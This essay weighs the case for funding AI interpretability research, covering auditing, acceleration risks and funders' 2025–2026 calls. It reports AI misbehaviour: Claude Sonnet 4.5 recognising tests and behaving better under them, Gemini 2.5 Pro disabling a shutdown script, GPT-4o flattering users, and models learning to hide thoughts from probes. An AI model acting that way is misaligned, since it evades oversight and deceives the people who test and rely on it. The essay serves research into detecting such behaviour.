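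The dispute between search and design is about q, which doesn't affect A. Olah ranked auditing first among the benefits of his work, ahead of deliberate design. Other benefits also remain even if search is what drives progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which keeps them from using models that nobody can explain. Olah also hoped to use networks as microscopes, by training one to predict something and then reading what it had learned, without letting it act. His example was extracting the knowledge of language inside Google Translate, rather than its translations. He didn't expect microscopes to compete with systems that act, but the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were trying something similar on a small scale.

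### Understanding that stops halfway

The H3 architecture suggests that interpretability research can accelerate progress without bringing a safety gain, although Olah's argument depends on the two arriving together. Knowing about induction heads helped H3's designers handle long texts with less computation, but it isn't obvious that anyone understands the resulting models better. Progress sped up a little without a shift to deliberate design. This resembles Raemon's worry that people might learn enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe.

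To include this, split q in two. Let q₁ be the chance that understanding gets good enough to speed AI up and then stops, and q₂ the chance that it goes on to make systems safer as well. The value becomes

A + q₂(D − C) − q₁C.

For the hopeful funder with q = 0.5, the total drops from 9 to −3 if q₁ is 0.4 and q₂ is 0.1. With these numbers, the research is worth funding only if understanding that speeds up AI has at least a 40% chance of later making it safer.

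This probably overstates the problem, because partial understanding should cause less acceleration than full understanding. If partial understanding caused a quarter as much harm, the total would be 3. C should also count only progress that wouldn't have happened anyway, which may exclude H3. The more experiments AI agents can run without help from interpretability, the less difference a discovery like H3 is likely to make.

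Olah expected interpretability to be useful well before it sped up progress, and said he would be more cautious if the speedup already seemed to be happening. By that standard, it is a mixed sign when interpretability research improves models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, defends the field against people who say it has led to no improvements, citing examples that include H3 and Zeiler and Fergus's filters. He wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" of this kind and to diversify away from AI safety. That is good advice for winning over other researchers, but a funder who worries about acceleration will see the same wins as evidence that q is rising.

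Potts also has a good reply to people who cite the bitter lesson against interpretability. He says researchers can use findings about a model's internals without building in human knowledge of the task. Early Transformers kept track of word order by giving each position a fixed label, which worked badly on long texts. Researchers studied the problem and found schemes that helped models handle far longer texts. He argues that more computation alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. But Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense", which includes informal analysis of how networks behave, so the example gives little support for funding research that reads neurons.

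Secrecy is one way to reduce C. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, supports interpretability but argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep their work closed when it could significantly advance AI's capabilities. He would like a network of people across organisations who share findings freely and promise not to use them to push capabilities forward. He accepts that this has real drawbacks for research. Secrecy would also lower A, because outsiders can't check or reuse findings they haven't seen. And it's hard to know what to keep secret, since work such as Anthropic's description of induction heads can look like basic science when it comes out.

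### What auditing adds to testing

The value of inspecting a model's internals depends on how many problems inspection finds that cheaper tests miss. Suppose ordinary tests catch 80% of a model's serious problems and inspection catches half. Inspection raises the share caught by 10 percentage points if the two methods miss problems independently, but adds nothing if it finds only problems the tests already caught. It is most valuable when the tests fail for a systematic reason, such as a model behaving well because it detects that it is being tested.

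*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, an unexpected improvement. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it and reran the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

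Subtracting a direction can have side effects, which might account for some of the 8%. Still, this is the best example so far of auditing by inspection, because the ordinary tests no longer measured what Anthropic wanted to know.

Potts had been looking for such a case, but in August 2025, before Anthropic published this audit, he admitted that he had no safety success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering that year, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

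Sometimes a simple method is enough, and researchers don't need to examine a model's internals. Google DeepMind also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was working through maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

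To measure A more fairly, Olah's team at OpenAI played the "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Amodei reports a later exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in which several teams found a problem that colleagues had planted in a language model, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not how many teams would have succeeded without them.

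An audit is also less reliable the more easily the model can get around it. Paul Christiano argues in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that if developers train a model not to appear to think certain thoughts, gradient descent will produce a model that hides them. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by having their probes read a frozen copy of the model. But a lab that uses the same probes for training and for the final audit will have trouble interpreting a clean result. Funders would be sensible to support audit methods that developers agree not to train against.

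### How much understanding to pay for

Christiano wants researchers to study very small parts of networks in great depth, without worrying yet about whether the methods scale. His main reason is that people almost never understand any part of a network well, so there is little to scale up. He thinks the simplest benefit is a warning, because someone with a reasonably complete account of a model's thinking could tell if it behaved well only because people were watching.

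He made this case in a comment on a 2021 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), in *Interpretability*, published the call's section on the subject, which Olah had written. At that time the largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 weights. A model with 100 billion weights contains two million pieces of that size. If each took a researcher a month, the whole model would take about 167,000 years of work. Christiano expects people to automate the steps they now do by hand. If AI agents could do each piece for $100, the bill would be $200 million, which a large lab could pay. (The month and the $100 are guesses, and the sum assumes that people can understand each piece separately.)

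Amodei is in more of a hurry. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on getting there within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses are right, the scan will arrive at least three years after such AI, unless it takes less than five years. He suggests using export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which could go to interpretability, but that wouldn't close a three-year gap.

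Anthropic also has the nearer goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It had found over 30 million features (directions in a model's activity that stand for concepts) in one medium-sized model, but Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% at most. Auditors may not need the rest, but they can't know in advance which features matter. Amodei is also open about hoping to sell interpretability in industries that need explanations, and he tells competitors who don't like this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

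At the other extreme, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) want funders to scale down mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its neurons and circuits, and to plan on the assumption that it will fail. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, compares this work to forecasting the weather by following every molecule. A leading model fills terabytes, they write, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. They expect a compression of more than a billion to one to lose the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

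Their history of the field is the stronger part of the case. One popular method for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced a network's output gave nearly the same result after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in a language model seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another collection of text. DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a model with 70 billion weights that handled one task, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

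The compression argument is less convincing. Olah expected the readable version of a network to be gigantic, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), not a kilobyte. Nobody holds all of Linux in mind, but people can maintain it because its parts have what Flint calls stories. It is still uncertain whether a network's parts have them, as the networks that add numbers by different methods show. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, can also lose unusual cases, since those patterns are summaries too. Hendrycks helped to develop that approach, so he isn't neutral either.

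Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock-face network, now takes a middle position. His team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but was disappointed by the progress, including its own. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction is working. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by its results on these measurable tasks.

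In practice this position is close to Hendrycks's. Both support using a direction such as the one that exposed Sonnet 4.5, even if no one knows how the neurons produce it.

A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it's nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have written in a plan that required this. Google DeepMind's own favourite example, the Sonnet 4.5 work, gives the objection some support, since the team says it began when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. But Newton is a famous success, so the argument, like histories of invention, is biased towards work that succeeded. A funder can hedge by giving most of the money to work with a measurable task and a smaller, fixed share to deep studies of small parts, with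 a set date for checking whether those studies are getting any easier.

### What funders have asked for

Funders have moved in Nanda's direction. Writing for Open Philanthropy in 2021, Olah distinguished known safety problems, which people can test for, from unknown ones that nobody thinks to test for. To catch the unknown ones, he wanted researchers to turn networks into algorithms that people can read. In their call for proposals, Bergal and Beckstead preferred a rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model to a looser understanding of the whole, and set the goal of fully understanding one modern network. InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30% of its neurons explained. They didn't ask researchers to compare their methods with others on a practical task.

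Four years later, applicants in some areas had to make such comparisons. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The money was for 21 areas of technical safety research, seven of them under model transparency. An equal split would have given those seven about $13 million, though Open Philanthropy didn't promise one.

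Only one of the seven was among its favourites, namely using a model's internals for practical goals such as steering it or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, says that applicants must compare such projects with the strongest methods that don't use the model's internals. Open Philanthropy also welcomed work on finding features, but preferred methods other than sparse autoencoders, which many people were already studying.

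Open Philanthropy advised applicants to avoid the seventh area, designing new networks that are easier to understand, if they had another idea. It wrote that the area has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its own staff might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. This area is the closest to Flint's hope for machines built to be explained. The low priority seems fair given the record so far, but it means little of this money would test whether such networks can work.

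Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, announced a narrower pilot programme in 2026, with applications due in May and decisions in the summer. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for work on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them away from it. Behaviour counts as deceptive here when a model's output contradicts what the model represents as true. The tools had to outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights. Schmidt Sciences also invited negative results showing where ordinary training consistently beats steering, and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

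Schmidt Sciences excluded research on making models reason more accurately, unless that research also measured the effect on deception. In terms of the formula, it is funding A and largely taking no position on q. This seems sensible for a funder unsure whether D is larger than C.

Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *AI Interpretability*, describes a contest between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing beforehand what it is, much as in Olah's auditing game. In a separate 2026 call on the science of trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. The call's subjects include methods that control what a system learns as well as what it outputs, so some interpretability work could qualify too.

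Government money seems less targeted at interpretability. Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to three programmes run by the UK's AI Security Institute, none of them specifically for interpretability: grants for systemic AI safety, a bounty for new evaluations and tools for agents, and a scheme for working with academics. Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require scans of AI models, because nobody yet knows what such a law should contain. He would rather they made companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

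Companies are also spending a good deal. Goodfire's February 2026 fundraising round was nearly four times the size of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for methods that improve models, so extra philanthropic money for those methods probably changes little. They have less reason to pay for replications, fair baselines and negative results about their own tools, and a philanthropist can fund that work fairly cheaply. For example, a small budget would cover the missing comparison for Goodfire's bird experiment.

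### Results that should move the money

The clearest evidence about A would come from an auditing contest with a control group. Some teams would get the model's weights and interpretability tools, while others could only talk to the model, with the same total budget. If half the teams without access find the planted problem and 80% of those with access do, the contest would need about 40 teams on each side for an 80% chance of showing the difference clearly. That's a lot of people, but AI agents can now do some of the investigating, and each team could examine several models. If the teams with access clearly win, funders should spend more on auditing tools. If the two groups keep tying on problems that testers find hard, the money should go to testers.

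Funders should ask for deception detectors to be tested on kinds of deception their makers never saw, and compared with a second model that reads only the text. They should also ask what share of a detector's flags would be false alarms at realistic frequencies of deception. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will be right about only 8% of the answers it flags. A detector that beats the text-only model with an acceptable rate of false alarms deserves a larger trial.

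For deep studies of small parts, Christiano suggests replacing part of a network with code that a person wrote from their understanding of it. The score is

(accuracy with the replacement − accuracy with the part removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with the part removed).

In Olah's work on neurons that detect curves, removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and a handwritten replacement recovered about half of that. Christiano thought this was the right kind of test but noted that the sample was small, and that even a crude substitute might recover half if removing neurons does unusual damage. He would like to see replacements that recover all of the lost accuracy or more. Funders could ask for such replacements for randomly chosen parts of a network, since curve detectors may be among the easiest, and record how many hours each one takes. If the hours fall over time, that would justify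 more funding. Christiano says he would change his advice if researchers had explained many small circuits but the work wasn't getting easier and they weren't learning anything general from it.

Testing deliberate design requires a contest between two groups with equal budgets, in which one chooses changes to a model after looking inside it and the other chooses without looking. If the group that looks inside wins repeatedly, and its changes still help on larger models, q is higher than sceptics think. Whether funders should then pay more depends on how well each group predicts where its new model will fail. If the group that looks inside also predicts failures better, there is some evidence for D, and the work deserves more money. If it makes faster progress but doesn't predict failures better, a funder who cares about safety should move the money from design to auditing.
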